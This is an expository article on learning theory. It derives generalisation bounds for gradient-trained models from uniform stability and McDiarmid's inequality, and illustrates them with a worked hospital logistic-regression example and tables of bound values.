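# Uniform stability and McDiarmid's inequality for models trained by gradient steps

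## Training on a finite sample, uniform stability and McDiarmid's inequality

A learning algorithm is uniformly stable if replacing any single training example changes the trained model's error on any test example by only a small amount. McDiarmid's inequality, a result from probability theory, implies that a quantity that depends on many independent inputs, but only slightly on any one of them, is rarely far from its average. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) combined the two to bound how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data.

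Most models now in use, from small regressions to language models with billions of weights, are trained by some form of gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in many small steps. The influence of a single example can therefore be traced by training twice, on two samples that differ in one example, and comparing how far apart the two sets of weights are after each step. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016) showed how to bound this distance in *Train faster, generalize better*, and most later work uses their method.

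### Training error and error on new data

Suppose a hospital has the records of n past patients and wants to predict how future patients will fare. The records form a sample S = (z_1, …, z_n), and we usually assume that each example z_i is drawn independently from one unknown distribution. A model is a list of numbers w, its weights. A loss function ℓ(w, z) measures how badly the model w does on example z, and throughout this section the loss lies between 0 and M.

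The empirical risk is the average loss on the sample, R_S(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(w, z_i). The population risk R(w) is the expected loss on a fresh draw from the same distribution. The hospital cares about R(w), but it doesn't know the distribution, so it can only compute R_S(w). The difference R(w) − R_S(w) is the generalisation gap.

Training tries to make the empirical risk small. The gradient ∇R_S(w) lists the slope of the empirical risk in each weight, so it points in the direction of steepest increase, and a gradient step moves the weights the opposite way:

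w_{t+1} = w_t − η ∇R_S(w_t)

Here η is the step size. After T steps the training stops, and A(S) stands for the weights it ends with. (Stochastic gradient descent, the version people mostly use on large data sets, replaces the full average with the gradient on one randomly chosen example or a small batch.)

When a model w is fixed before the sample is collected, R_S(w) is a fairly reliable estimate of R(w). The losses of w on the n examples are independent random numbers between 0 and M, each with mean R(w). By Hoeffding's inequality (1963), the probability that their average falls short of R(w) by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²/M²). Setting this bound equal to δ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, R(w) exceeds R_S(w) by at most M·sqrt(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For losses between 0 and 1, a sample of 10,000 and a failure probability of 1%, this limit is about 0.015.

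Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly when the same data are used to choose the model. Suppose 1,000 models each answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and each answer is right with probability one half, independently of the others. For any one model named in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives at most about a 1% chance of getting 65 or more right (the true figure is about 0.2%). But the best of the thousand will typically get about 65 right, and its accuracy on new questions is still 50%. Which model is best depends on all 100 questions, so its losses on those questions are no longer independent draws with mean R(w). Gradient descent also uses the data to select a model, but from a continuum of models.

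The older approach bounds the gap for every model the algorithm could output. The bound includes a term that grows with the richness of that collection. The best-known measure of richness is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new point by a vote among the closest training points, can reproduce any labelling, which makes its VC dimension, and therefore the bound, infinite. Yet each training example affects only the predictions in its own neighbourhood. Rogers and Wagner used this in 1978 to bound the error of such classifiers, and Devroye and Wagner extended the results the following year. Kearns and Ron named the underlying notion "hypothesis stability" in 1999. Bousquet and Elisseeff, who recount this history, took up the same idea of studying what the algorithm does with its data instead of everything it could output.

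### McDiarmid's inequality

Let f be a function of n independent inputs z_1, …, z_n. Suppose that changing the i-th input, with all the others held fixed, never moves the value of f by more than c_i. This is the bounded differences property. McDiarmid's inequality, from 1989, then gives for every t > 0

P(f − E f ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t² / Σ c_i²)

and the same bound holds for falling below the mean. The inputs needn't be numbers (they can be patient records), and f needn't be a sum or have any tidy formula, which is what makes the result so useful for something as messy as the output of a training run.

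Zhao's lecture notes, *Probabilistic Methods in Combinatorics*, give the full proof, which reveals the inputs one at a time. Let V_i be the expected value of f once z_1, …, z_i are known and the rest are still random, so that V_0 = E f and V_n = f. The sequence V_0, …, V_n is a martingale, meaning that given z_1, …, z_i, the expected value of V_{i+1} is V_i. The deviation f − E f is the sum of the n increments V_i − V_{i−1}, so it is enough to control each increment.

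With the first i − 1 inputs fixed, changing z_i changes f by at most c_i for any setting of the later inputs. Because the inputs are independent, the later ones have the same distribution whatever the value of z_i, so averaging f over them preserves this bound. The possible values of V_i therefore all lie in an interval of length c_i.

Now a lemma of Hoeffding's applies. If a random variable X has mean zero and lies in an interval of length c, then E exp(sX) ≤ exp(s²c²/8) for every s ≥ 0. (The exponential curve lies below its chord over the interval, so the worst case is a variable that takes only the two end values, and a short calculation finishes that case.) Peeling off the increments from the last to the first multiplies these bounds together:

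E exp(s(f − E f)) ≤ exp(s² Σ c_i² / 8)

Markov's inequality then shows that f exceeds its mean by at least t with probability at most exp(−st + s² Σ c_i²/8). Choosing s = 4t/Σ c_i² minimizes this bound and gives the stated result. Zhao points out that if one used only the fact that each increment has absolute value at most c_i, it could range over an interval of length 2c_i, and the exponent would be four times smaller.

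Replacing one number in a set of n numbers between 0 and M changes their mean by at most M/n. Every c_i is therefore M/n, the sum of their squares is M²/n, and the bound becomes exp(−2nt²/M²), which is Hoeffding's inequality. McDiarmid's inequality extends this guarantee to functions where each input has a limited effect but the inputs interact in complicated ways. The generalisation gap of a trained model is such a function, provided that training doesn't amplify the effect of one example.

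### Uniform stability

Call two samples of size n neighbouring if they differ in exactly one example. A learning algorithm A is uniformly stable with constant γ if, for every pair of neighbouring samples S and S′ and every possible test example z,

|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S′), z)| ≤ γ

This is a worst case over every sample, every replacement and every test point, including ones the distribution would almost never produce. When training is itself random, for example in the order it visits the examples, Hardt and colleagues average the loss over that randomness (the seed) before comparing the two runs. For now, we assume training is deterministic.

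Suppose the examples are numbers between 0 and 1, the model is a single number w, the loss is (w − z)², and the algorithm outputs the average of the sample. Replacing one example moves the average by at most 1/n, which changes the loss at any z by at most 2/n, so γ = 2/n. Bousquet and Elisseeff found that γ also scales as 1/n for a much wider family of algorithms that minimise the training loss plus a penalty on large weights, including support vector machines and ridge regression.

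Many algorithms fail this test, though. Kutin and Niyogi (2002), in *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error*, give the example of choosing the classifier with the lowest training error from a finite list. Unless the algorithm always chooses the same classifier, there is some sample on which replacing a single example changes the choice, and the sensitivity at that sample doesn't shrink with n. A loss that is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one causes a similar problem. It can change only by 0 or 1, so any algorithm whose predictions ever depend on a single example has γ = 1. Bousquet and Elisseeff avoid this by applying a loss to the classifier's real-valued output before rounding it to a label. Their loss slopes down from 1 to 0 over a margin, and stability theory generally works with losses of this kind.

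### The expected gap is at most γ

We can now bound the average gap by swapping one example at a time. We draw a sample S and, separately, a fresh example z_i′ for each position i. Let S^(i) be S with z_i replaced by z_i′.

Look at one term of the empirical risk, ℓ(A(S), z_i), the loss on an example that took part in training. The examples are independent draws from one distribution, so exchanging the names z_i and z_i′ changes no probabilities, and

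E ℓ(A(S), z_i) = E ℓ(A(S^(i)), z_i′)

In both expressions the test example belongs to the training sample. The population risk, on the other hand, has expectation E ℓ(A(S), z_i′), because z_i′ is fresh as far as S is concerned. Subtract one from the other and average over i:

E[R(A(S)) − R_S(A(S))] = (1/n) Σ E[ℓ(A(S), z_i′) − ℓ(A(S^(i)), z_i′)]

Each term on the right is the difference in loss on one test example between two models trained on neighbouring samples. Uniform stability bounds each difference by γ, so the expected gap is at most γ in absolute value.

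The identity is exact, and it shows that overfitting, on average, is how much better the model does on an example because it trained on that example. The identity depends only on the average change in loss at the swapped example, so it requires far less than uniform stability. For the averaging algorithm above, the expected gap is twice the variance of the examples divided by n, which is at most 1/(2n), while γ is 2/n.

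### From the average to a single sample

A bound on the expected gap is a weak guarantee for someone who has one sample and will train once, because a gap that is large and positive on half of all samples and equally large and negative on the other half has expectation zero. To bound how much the gap varies from sample to sample, we apply McDiarmid's inequality with the gap as the function f.

Replace one example, z_i by z_i′, and retrain. The population risk changes by at most γ, because the loss at every point does. In the empirical risk, n − 1 of the examples are the same as before, and the loss on each changes by at most γ, so together they contribute at most γ to the change in the average. The remaining term compares the old model on z_i with the new model on z_i′. These are different examples and stability has no bearing on them, but both losses lie between 0 and M and carry weight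 1/n, so this term changes by at most M/n. The gap therefore has bounded differences

c_i = 2γ + M/n

and the sum of the squares is (2nγ + M)²/n. Putting this into McDiarmid's inequality, setting the probability equal to δ and adding the expected gap gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(A(S)) − R_S(A(S)) ≤ γ + (2nγ + M)·sqrt(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

This is the Bousquet–Elisseeff bound. The constants in the 2002 paper are different because it defines stability by removing an example instead of replacing it. If γ_del is the largest change in loss from a removal, the paper's bound is 2γ_del + (4nγ_del + M)·sqrt(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). Replacing an example amounts to removing one and adding another, so it changes the loss by at most 2γ_del, and substituting γ = 2γ_del into the formula above gives the paper's bound exactly. Kutin and Niyogi restate the theorem in terms of replacement with somewhat looser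 constants, equivalent to bounded differences of 2γ + 2M/n. That counts the M/n term twice, and Bousquet and Elisseeff note in their proof that once is enough.

For the averaging algorithm, nγ = 2 and M = 1, so the bracket equals 5. With 10,000 examples and δ = 1%, the bound is about 0.076, five times the bound for a model fixed in advance. That is a fairly modest increase, given that the algorithm used the data to choose the model.

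If γ is of order 1/n, the bracket stays constant as the sample grows and the whole bound shrinks like 1/√n. Greater stability than that barely helps. *Generalization and Stability*, a set of lecture slides by Rosasco and Poggio, gives the example of an algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same function. It has γ = 0, but its bound still shrinks only like 1/√n, because the ordinary sampling error of a fixed model remains. If γ falls only like 1/√n, as it can after long training, the stability term stops shrinking. This is a defect of the proof, which *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026) finished repairing.

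### Following two runs step by step

What remains is to find γ for an actual training procedure. Bousquet and Elisseeff did it for algorithms that return the exact minimiser of some objective. Gradient descent usually stops short of any minimiser, and a neural network may have many, so Hardt and colleagues analysed the steps themselves. (From here on, t counts training steps.)

Let w_t and w_t′ be the weights after t steps of two training runs that start from the same weights but use neighbouring samples. The distance between them is D_t = ‖w_t − w_t′‖, so D_0 = 0. Each step applies an update rule U, a function that takes the current weights and returns new ones. We bound the growth of D_t using two properties of U. The expansion factor ρ is the largest ratio ‖U(v) − U(w)‖ / ‖v − w‖ over all pairs of distinct weights v and w, and σ is the farthest that U can move the weights in one step.

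If both runs apply the same update at step t, the definition of ρ gives

D_{t+1} ≤ ρ D_t

If they apply different updates, each with movement at most σ, then

D_{t+1} ≤ min(ρ, 1)·D_t + 2σ

This is the growth recursion. The second line has two short proofs, one for each value of the minimum. In one, each run moves by at most σ, so the distance between them grows by at most 2σ, however much the update stretches distances. In the other, if both runs had applied the first run's update, they would be at most ρD_t apart. The second run applied its own update instead, but the two updates land at most 2σ apart when they start from the same point, so the distance is at most ρD_t + 2σ.

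The correction in that argument is often much smaller than 2σ. Writing e_t for the largest distance between the results of the two updates when both start from the same weights, the argument shows that

D_{t+1} ≤ ρ D_t + e_t

whatever the updates are. So the recursion has two ingredients: the discrepancy that the replaced example injects at each step, and the factor by which the update multiplies the distance already there.

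### What the loss function does to the recursion

Both ingredients depend on the shape of the loss, and four standard conditions cover most cases.

A loss is G-Lipschitz if moving the weights by some distance changes the loss on any example by at most G times that distance. For a differentiable loss this means that no example's gradient is ever longer than G. The condition does two jobs. It limits the injected discrepancy: a gradient step on one example moves the weights by at most ηG, so if one run steps on z_i where the other steps on z_i′, the results lie at most 2ηG apart. In full-batch descent, where each step averages over the whole sample, the two gradients share n − 1 of their n terms and the discrepancy is at most 2ηG/n. Secondly, it converts distance between weights into difference in loss, which is the quantity that uniform stability concerns:

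γ ≤ G·D_T

provided D_T is a bound that holds for all neighbouring samples. A bound of that kind on the final weights goes by the name of uniform argument stability, and it is stronger than uniform stability, because two quite different sets of weights can have nearly the same losses.

The other three conditions govern the expansion factor. For example, a single weight w with the loss (a/2)w² has curvature a and gradient aw. A gradient step therefore multiplies w by 1 − ηa and the distance between any two starting points by |1 − ηa|.

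A loss is β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. In the example, this means that the curvature a lies between −β and β. When a is negative, a gradient step moves two points further apart, multiplying the distance between them by up to 1 + ηβ. Hardt and colleagues show that no β-smooth loss, in any number of dimensions, gives a larger factor.

A loss is convex if it never drops below any of its tangents: ℓ(v) ≥ ℓ(w) + ⟨∇ℓ(w), v − w⟩ for all v and w, where the angle brackets denote the inner product. In the example that rules out negative a. Two points in a valley move towards each other, and as long as η ≤ 2/β they don't overshoot so far that they end up farther apart than they began. The factor is then at most 1 and the update is non-expansive. In higher dimensions the proof expands the squared distance after the step. With Δ for the difference between the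 two gradients, it equals

‖v − w‖² − 2η⟨Δ, v − w⟩ + η²‖Δ‖²

By a standard result, the inner product is at least ‖Δ‖²/β for a convex β-smooth loss, so the last two terms sum to at most −η(2/β − η)‖Δ‖². This bound is zero or negative exactly when η ≤ 2/β.

A loss is μ-strongly convex if its value at any v exceeds its tangent at any w by at least (μ/2)‖v − w‖², which means its curvature is at least μ everywhere. A gradient step on such a loss brings two points closer together. Hardt and colleagues show that the step multiplies their distance by at most 1 − ηβμ/(β + μ) when η ≤ 2/(β + μ). For shorter steps, η ≤ 1/β, they use the factor 1 − ημ, which matches the one-weight example with a = μ.

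Some training methods also project the weights back onto a convex set, such as a ball of fixed radius, after every step. Projecting two points onto a convex set never increases the distance between them, so all of these factors still hold.

When ρ stays the same from step to step, unrolling the recursion gives

D_T ≤ e_0 ρ^(T−1) + e_1 ρ^(T−2) + … + e_{T−1}

Each discrepancy is multiplied by ρ at every later step. If ρ = 1, the discrepancies add. If ρ < 1, the early ones shrink, and if ρ > 1, those from the first few steps can dominate the rest.

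## Full-batch gradient descent on a smooth convex loss, worked from start to finish

Full-batch gradient descent on a smooth convex loss is the simplest case in which the whole argument works. Every step uses all n examples, so the replaced example contributes to each step with weight 1/n. Training adds no randomness. If the step size is small enough, a step on the same data never moves two runs farther apart.

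We assume that the loss on every example is convex, β-smooth and G-Lipschitz, and that its values lie in an interval of length M. A convex function that is bounded above over all possible weights must be constant, so the weights have to stay in a bounded region for the last assumption to hold. We can ensure this by projecting them back onto a ball after each step, which leaves the derivation below unchanged.

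### Splitting one step in two

Let S and S′ differ only in their k-th example, which is z_k in S and z_k′ in S′. Both runs start from the same weights, and after t steps they are at w_t and w_t′, a distance D_t apart. Write U(w) = w − η∇R_S(w) for a gradient step on S. The run on S′ takes a slightly different step. If we add and subtract η∇R_S(w_t′), the difference between the two runs after the step becomes

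w_{t+1} − w_{t+1}′ = [U(w_t) − U(w_t′)] + η[∇R_{S′}(w_t′) − ∇R_S(w_t′)]

The bracket on the left is the difference between the results of applying the same update U at two different points. R_S is an average of convex β-smooth losses, so it is also convex and β-smooth, which makes U non-expansive when η ≤ 2/β. The bracket therefore has length at most D_t.

The bracket on the right compares two different updates from the same place, so the n − 1 shared terms cancel and only the replaced example is left:

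(η/n)[∇ℓ(w_t′, z_k′) − ∇ℓ(w_t′, z_k)]

Neither gradient is longer than G, so this vector has length at most 2ηG/n, and the growth recursion is

D_{t+1} ≤ D_t + 2ηG/n

Chen, Jin and Yu (2018) give this derivation for gradient descent in *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms*. They assume η ≤ 1/β, the usual choice for making the training loss converge, but the step is non-expansive up to η = 2/β. On a quadratic loss with curvature β and its minimum at 0, a step size of exactly 2/β sends w to −w and back, so the loss never falls, but two runs stay the same distance apart. With η = 3/β the distance doubles at every step, and the argument no longer holds.

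Nikolakakis, Karbasi and Kalogerias (2023), in *Select without Fear*, reach the same inequality in a different way, by treating a full-batch step as the average of n single-example steps w − η∇ℓ(w, z_j). For each of the n − 1 shared examples, the single-example step leaves the two runs at most D_t apart. For the replaced example, the two runs use different losses and each moves by at most ηG, so they end up at most D_t + 2ηG apart. Averaging these n bounds gives D_t + 2ηG/n.

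Their version extends easily to mini-batches. Suppose each step averages the gradient over m of the n examples, chosen by a rule that ignores the data (it may be random or cycle through the sample). If the batch contains the replaced example, the distance grows by at most 2ηG/m, and otherwise it doesn't grow. Each batch contains m of the n positions, so if we average the distance over all n positions that the replaced example could occupy, each step adds at most (m/n)·(2ηG/m) = 2ηG/n. The expected gap depends only on this average, so the same bound on it holds for all such schedules. McDiarmid's inequality needs a bound for each position separately, which full-batch descent provides.

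### Adding up the steps

The two runs start together, so after T steps

D_T ≤ 2GηT/n

and, since the loss is G-Lipschitz,

γ ≤ 2G²ηT/n

One example can push the weights by at most ηG/n in a step, or GηT/n over all of training. Replacing the example removes that push and adds another, possibly in the opposite direction, which gives the factor of 2. If the step size varies, the sum of the step sizes replaces ηT. The number of weights does not appear in either bound, and β matters only through the limit on η.

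Hardt and colleagues obtain the same formula for stochastic gradient descent, but there it holds on average over the seed. Here it holds for every pair of neighbouring samples, so we can go straight to McDiarmid's inequality. Replacing one example changes the generalisation gap by at most 2γ + M/n, or (4G²ηT + M)/n, and the Bousquet–Elisseeff bound becomes

R(w_T) − R_S(w_T) ≤ 2G²ηT/n + (4G²ηT + M)·sqrt(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

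with probability at least 1 − δ.

### Ten thousand patient records

Suppose the hospital wants to predict which patients will return within a month, and fits a logistic regression to n = 10,000 past records. Each record has a vector of measurements x, scaled to have length at most 1, and a label y, which is +1 if the patient came back and −1 if not. The loss is ln(1 + exp(−y⟨w, x⟩)). Its gradient is never longer than x, so G = 1. Its curvature is at most 1/4, so any step size up to 8 works. Training starts at w = 0 and projects w onto the ball of radius 1. Inside that ball the loss lies between about 0.31 and 1.31, a range of width 1, so M = 1. The hospital accepts a failure probability of δ = 0.01.

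The first case is ηT = 1, for example ten steps of size 0.1. The final weights of two runs on neighbouring samples differ by at most 2/10,000, so γ = 0.0002. This is the same stability constant as the averaging algorithm's at this sample size, so the bound is again 0.076. If the average loss on the records is 0.60, the hospital can say with 99% confidence that the expected loss on future patients is at most 0.676.

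With ηT = 100, for example from 100 steps of size 1, the stability constant is γ = 0.02, so the expected gap is at most 0.02. But replacing one record may change the gap by as much as 2γ + M/n = 0.0401. The squares of these changes sum to 16.08 over the 10,000 records, and the deviation term is the square root of 16.08 × ln(100)/2, which is 6.08. The full bound is therefore 6.1, which is vacuous because the loss ranges over an interval of length 1 and the gap can never exceed 1.

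The table splits the bound into its three terms. The sampling term is M·sqrt(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), which applies even to a model fixed in advance because the sample is finite. The stability term is 4G²ηT·sqrt(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

| Total step length ηT | Expected gap (γ) | Sampling term | Stability term | Whole bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.015 | 0.061 | 0.076 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.607 | 0.624 |
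| 16 | 0.0032 | 0.015 | 0.971 | 0.990 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.015 | 6.070 | 6.105 |

The whole bound reaches 1 at ηT ≈ 16.2. Nearly all of it comes from the stability term, which is sqrt(2n·ln(1/δ)) times γ, or about 303γ at this sample size, however long training lasts. With a million records, a hundred times as many, the bound stays below 1 until ηT is about 164, which is only about ten times as much training. The bound on the expected gap, by contrast, stays below 1 until ηT = n/2, which is 5,000 for the original sample.

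Would anyone want to train as long as ηT = 100? By a standard convergence result that Chen and colleagues quote, the training loss after T steps exceeds its minimum by at most 2‖w_0 − w*‖²/(ηT), where w* is the minimiser and η ≤ 1/β. In the hospital's ball w* is at most 1 away from the start, so this is at most 2/(ηT). Adding the expected gap, the model's expected loss on new patients exceeds the best achievable in the ball by at most

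2ηT/n + 2/(ηT)

This is smallest at ηT = √n = 100, where it equals 0.04. At ηT = 16 it is 0.128, because the training loss may still be well above its minimum. So the training length with the best guarantee on average is about six times the length at which the high-probability guarantee becomes useless. Both lengths grow like √n, so a larger sample doesn't change this ratio.

### Matching lower bounds

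The propagation argument's stability bound of 2G²ηT/n for gradient descent is tight in the worst case. Chen and colleagues show this with a single weight w and a loss that is Gw on some examples and −Gw on others. If every example in S has loss Gw, the run moves down by ηG at each step and ends at w_0 − GηT. If S′ has one example with loss −Gw, the average slope falls from G to G(n − 2)/n, and the run ends 2GηT/n higher. The loss on any example then differs by exactly 2G²ηT/n. A linear loss has no curvature to bring the two runs closer, so the differences introduced at each step add up in full.

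In that example the weights travel a distance of GηT and might leave a bounded region, but the same thing happens close to the start. If n is odd and there is one more Gw example than −Gw examples, swapping a Gw example for a −Gw example changes the average slope from G/n to −G/n. The two runs then finish on opposite sides of the starting point, each GηT/n away from it. With 10,001 records and ηT = 100, that distance is about 0.01, well inside the hospital's ball.

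A lower bound on γ doesn't settle how large the gap itself can be, because the bad pairs of samples might hardly ever occur. Nikolakakis and colleagues therefore bound the gap directly. The core of their example is a coin flip. Let z be +1 or −1 with equal probability, let the loss be Gzw, and start at w = 0. Write z̄ for the average of z over the sample. After T steps the weight is

w_T = −GηT·z̄

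The population risk is zero for every w, because new coin flips average to zero. The empirical risk at w_T is G·z̄·w_T = −G²ηT·z̄², and z̄² has expectation 1/n. The expected gap is therefore G²ηT/n, half the upper bound. The gap arises because the model fits whichever side came up more often in the sample, which does not reduce its expected loss on new data.

Their full construction spreads the coin flips over many weights and adds one weight with a curved loss, so that the smoothness constant can be any β. For every sample size, every T, every step size up to 1/β and every batch schedule that ignores the data, they find a convex problem whose expected gap is at least G²ηT/(2n). Together with the upper bound, this determines the worst-case expected gap to within a factor of four. Picking batches at random therefore has no advantage over full-batch descent in this worst case, and any advantage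 has to come from how fast the training loss falls.

Chen and colleagues give another, more statistical argument that the rate can't improve. A trained model's expected loss exceeds the best possible by at most its stability constant plus the training loss still left to remove. On some smooth convex problem, no method can get closer to the best possible than a constant times 1/√n, because n observations cannot reliably distinguish two almost identical distributions. The stability constant and the remaining training loss must therefore add up to at least that much. Suppose the stability constant is s/n after T steps, for some number s. If we take n proportional to s², the remaining training loss must be at least a constant divided by s. Gradient descent reduces that loss as fast as 1/(ηT), so s must be at least of order ηT.

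A method that fits the data quickly has to be sensitive to it. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, the stability bounds had the right dependence on n and T, and they tracked the generalisation gap of logistic regression better than simple bounds that hold for every model at once.

### Test risk, single predictions and the final weights

The hospital might also ask whether training on a different 10,000 patients would have given a model with similar risk, a similar prediction for a particular patient, or similar weights. McDiarmid's inequality applies to these quantities too, although none of them involves the empirical risk.

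Replacing one record changes both the population risk and the loss on any one patient by at most γ, so every c_i is γ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the population risk exceeds its mean over samples by at most

γ·sqrt(n·ln(1/δ)/2) = 2G²ηT·sqrt(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

The same bound holds for the loss on one patient, provided the hospital chooses that patient before collecting the sample. For ηT = 1 the bound is 0.030, which is half the stability term of the gap because γ appears once instead of twice. The bound also has no sampling term.

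The final weights are a vector, and McDiarmid's inequality is about a single number, so they take a little more work. We start with the typical size of the deviation. The Efron–Stein inequality says that the variance of a function f of independent inputs is at most half the sum, over the inputs, of the expected squared change in f when we redraw that input:

Var f ≤ ½ Σ E(f(S) − f(S^(i)))²

The Efron–Stein inequality, Var(f) ≤ ½ Σ E[(f(S) − f(S^i))²], where S^i is S with z_i replaced by an independent draw, follows from the increments V_i − V_{i−1} in the proof of McDiarmid's inequality. The increments are uncorrelated, so the variance of f is the sum of their expected squares. Each increment is an average, over the later inputs, of the difference between f and its mean over z_i alone. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so the expected square of each increment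 is at most the expected variance of f when only z_i is random. That variance is half the expected squared difference between the values of f at two independent draws of z_i, which gives the factor ½.

Applying this to each weight and adding the results, we get

E‖w_T − E w_T‖² ≤ (n/2)·(2GηT/n)² = 2G²(ηT)²/n

so the root mean squared distance of the final weights from their mean is at most GηT·sqrt(2/n). That is 0.014 for ηT = 1.

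For a high-probability version, let h(S) be the distance ‖w_T − E w_T‖. This is a single number, and by the triangle inequality replacing one example changes it by at most D_T. Its mean is no larger than the root mean square we just found. McDiarmid's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖w_T − E w_T‖ ≤ GηT·sqrt(2/n)·(1 + sqrt(ln(1/δ)))

which is 0.044 for ηT = 1. The bound is the same for a model with ten weights and one with ten billion. Had we applied McDiarmid's inequality to each weight separately, the number of weights would have come in.

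The table gives the training length at which each of these bounds reaches its limit and becomes uninformative. The loss has a range of 1, two points in the hospital's ball are at most 2 apart, and the root mean squared distance from the mean is at most 1.

| Quantity | Bound at ηT = 1 | Bound at ηT = 100 | Informative up to ηT ≈ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation gap, 99% of samples | 0.076 | 6.1 | 16 |
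| Population risk, or loss on one patient, above its mean, 99% of samples | 0.030 | 3.0 | 33 |
| Distance of final weights from their mean, 99% of samples | 0.044 | 4.4 | 45 |
| Distance of final weights from their mean, root mean square | 0.014 | 1.4 | 71 |
| Generalisation gap, on average | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 5,000 |

Constants determine the order of the first four rows. The gap has the smallest limit because γ counts twice in it, and the weights have a larger limit than the loss mainly because the ball has diameter 2 while the loss has a range of 1. All four limits grow like √n because one example moves each quantity by an amount of order ηT/n, and the random contributions of n independent examples partly cancel, so their total is about √n times that. The limit in the last row grows like n because the expected gap involves the influence of only one example at a time.

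How much of this scatter is real? The coin-flip loss gives an answer, at least for a model that has nothing to learn. Take G = 1, n = 10,000 and ηT = 100, without projection. The average z̄ has a standard deviation of 0.01, so the final weight −100·z̄ has a standard deviation of 1, against an Efron–Stein bound of 1.41. The loss on an example with z = 1 equals the weight, so it scatters just as widely. No cleverer inequality could rescue these two quantities. They stop concentrating when ηT is around √n, because the weight drifts in whichever direction the sample happens to lean, and longer training carries it farther. (The population risk is zero here whatever the weight. With a biased coin it scatters too, though by at most half as much.)

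The gap equals 100·z̄², which is 0.01 on average and below about 0.067 in 99% of samples, whereas the stability term in the McDiarmid bound is 6.07. The weight is proportional to the sample's chance imbalance and the gap is proportional to the square of that imbalance, so the gap shrinks like 1/n while the weight shrinks like 1/√n. McDiarmid's inequality doesn't capture this faster rate because it uses only the largest change that one example can cause. Concentration results designed for stable algorithms give much tighter bounds.

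### The same argument in 2026

Researchers still use this template for new training procedures. Computers store weights with limited precision, and Shin and Park (2026), in *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters*, study what happens when the weights must lie on a grid with spacing Δ, so that training rounds every update. One of their cases is a model with a single weight, in which each step uses one randomly drawn example and rounds to the nearest grid point. They follow two runs on neighbouring samples, just as above. When both runs draw a shared example, the rounded step is still non-expansive for η < 2/β. When they draw the replaced example, which happens with probability 1/n, the runs move apart by at most 2ηG + Δ. Adding up T steps gives, on average over the seed,

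γ ≤ (2ηG + Δ)·GT/n

As the grid becomes finer, this turns back into 2G²ηT/n. Rounding has changed the size of the injected discrepancy and nothing else.

Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, use the other half of the template, which turns stability into a guarantee for a single sample. They train classifiers to do well on the group on which performance is worst, such as blond men in celebrity photographs where most blond people are women. They learn the settings for the penalties in the training objective from validation data instead of trying a list of them. Their high-probability bound on the worst group's risk includes a stability term inversely proportional to the size of the smallest training group. The stability comes from a strongly convex penalty on the weights, so the term does not grow with the number of steps.

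## Gradient descent run for longer: why McDiarmid's bound fails and what replaced it

Full-batch gradient descent on a smooth convex loss has its best guarantee on average at ηT = √n, where the bound on γ is of order 1/√n. The expected gap therefore vanishes as the sample grows. The stability term of the Bousquet–Elisseeff bound, γ·sqrt(2n·ln(1/δ)), does not shrink, because the √n cancels. For the hospital's logistic regression, with G = M = 1 and δ = 1%, this term is 6.07 at every sample size, so the bound is vacuous.

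Training with a penalty on large weights has the same problem. Feldman and Vondrák (2019), in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, point out that it also reaches its best expected loss when γ is of order 1/√n. Earlier work had left a high-probability guarantee for both methods as an open problem.

### Where the factor √n comes from

The bounded difference 2γ + M/n covers the case where the other n − 1 training losses all move by γ in one direction while the population risk moves by γ in the other. The 2002 argument uses this value for every example.

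The coin-flip loss from the previous section shows how rare that case can be. With G = 1, the loss is zw and the trained weight is −ηT·z̄. Replacing a +1 by a −1 raises the weight by 2ηT/n, which equals γ. The loss then rises by γ on every example with z = +1 and falls by γ on every example with z = −1. A typical sample has almost equal numbers of each, so the average training loss barely moves. The gap changes by about 2γ|z̄|, and with 10,000 examples |z̄| is typically 0.01. All the losses move together only if every flip in the sample came up the same way, which has probability 2^(−9,999), but McDiarmid's inequality takes its c_i from such a sample.

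The cancellation also occurs beyond coin flips. If a model trains without z_i, then z_i is a fresh example, so the model's loss on z_i, averaged over the possible values of z_i, equals its population risk. This holds for each of the n examples, but the 2002 argument doesn't use it.

### A sum of weakly interacting functions

Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, turn this observation into a problem about sums. As before, S^(i) is the sample in which a fresh example z_i′ takes the place of z_i. Let

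g_i(S) = E′[R(A(S^(i))) − ℓ(A(S^(i)), z_i)]

where E′ averages over z_i′ alone. So g_i compares the loss on new data with the loss on z_i, for a model that never trained on z_i. The sum of the g_i is close to n times the generalisation gap. Putting A(S^(i)) in place of A(S) changes the population risk by at most γ and the loss on z_i by at most γ, and there are n such terms, so

|n·(R(A(S)) − R_S(A(S))) − Σ g_i| ≤ 2γn

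The functions g_i satisfy three conditions:

- If we fix all the other examples and average g_i over z_i, the result is zero, because A(S^(i)) does not depend on z_i.
- If we fix z_i and average over all the other examples, the result lies between −M and M.
- Replacing any other example z_j changes g_i by at most 2γ, since each of the two losses in it changes by at most γ.

From here on the learning algorithm drops out, and the question is how large a sum of functions with these properties can be.

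If we fix z_i, g_i is a function of n − 1 inputs with bounded differences 2γ, so by McDiarmid's inequality it deviates from its mean by order γ√n. Adding n such deviations gives n√n·γ, and dividing by n gives the familiar γ√n. The n deviations are nearly uncorrelated, but as Bousquet and colleagues note, this calculation would give the same answer if they were all copies of a single random variable.

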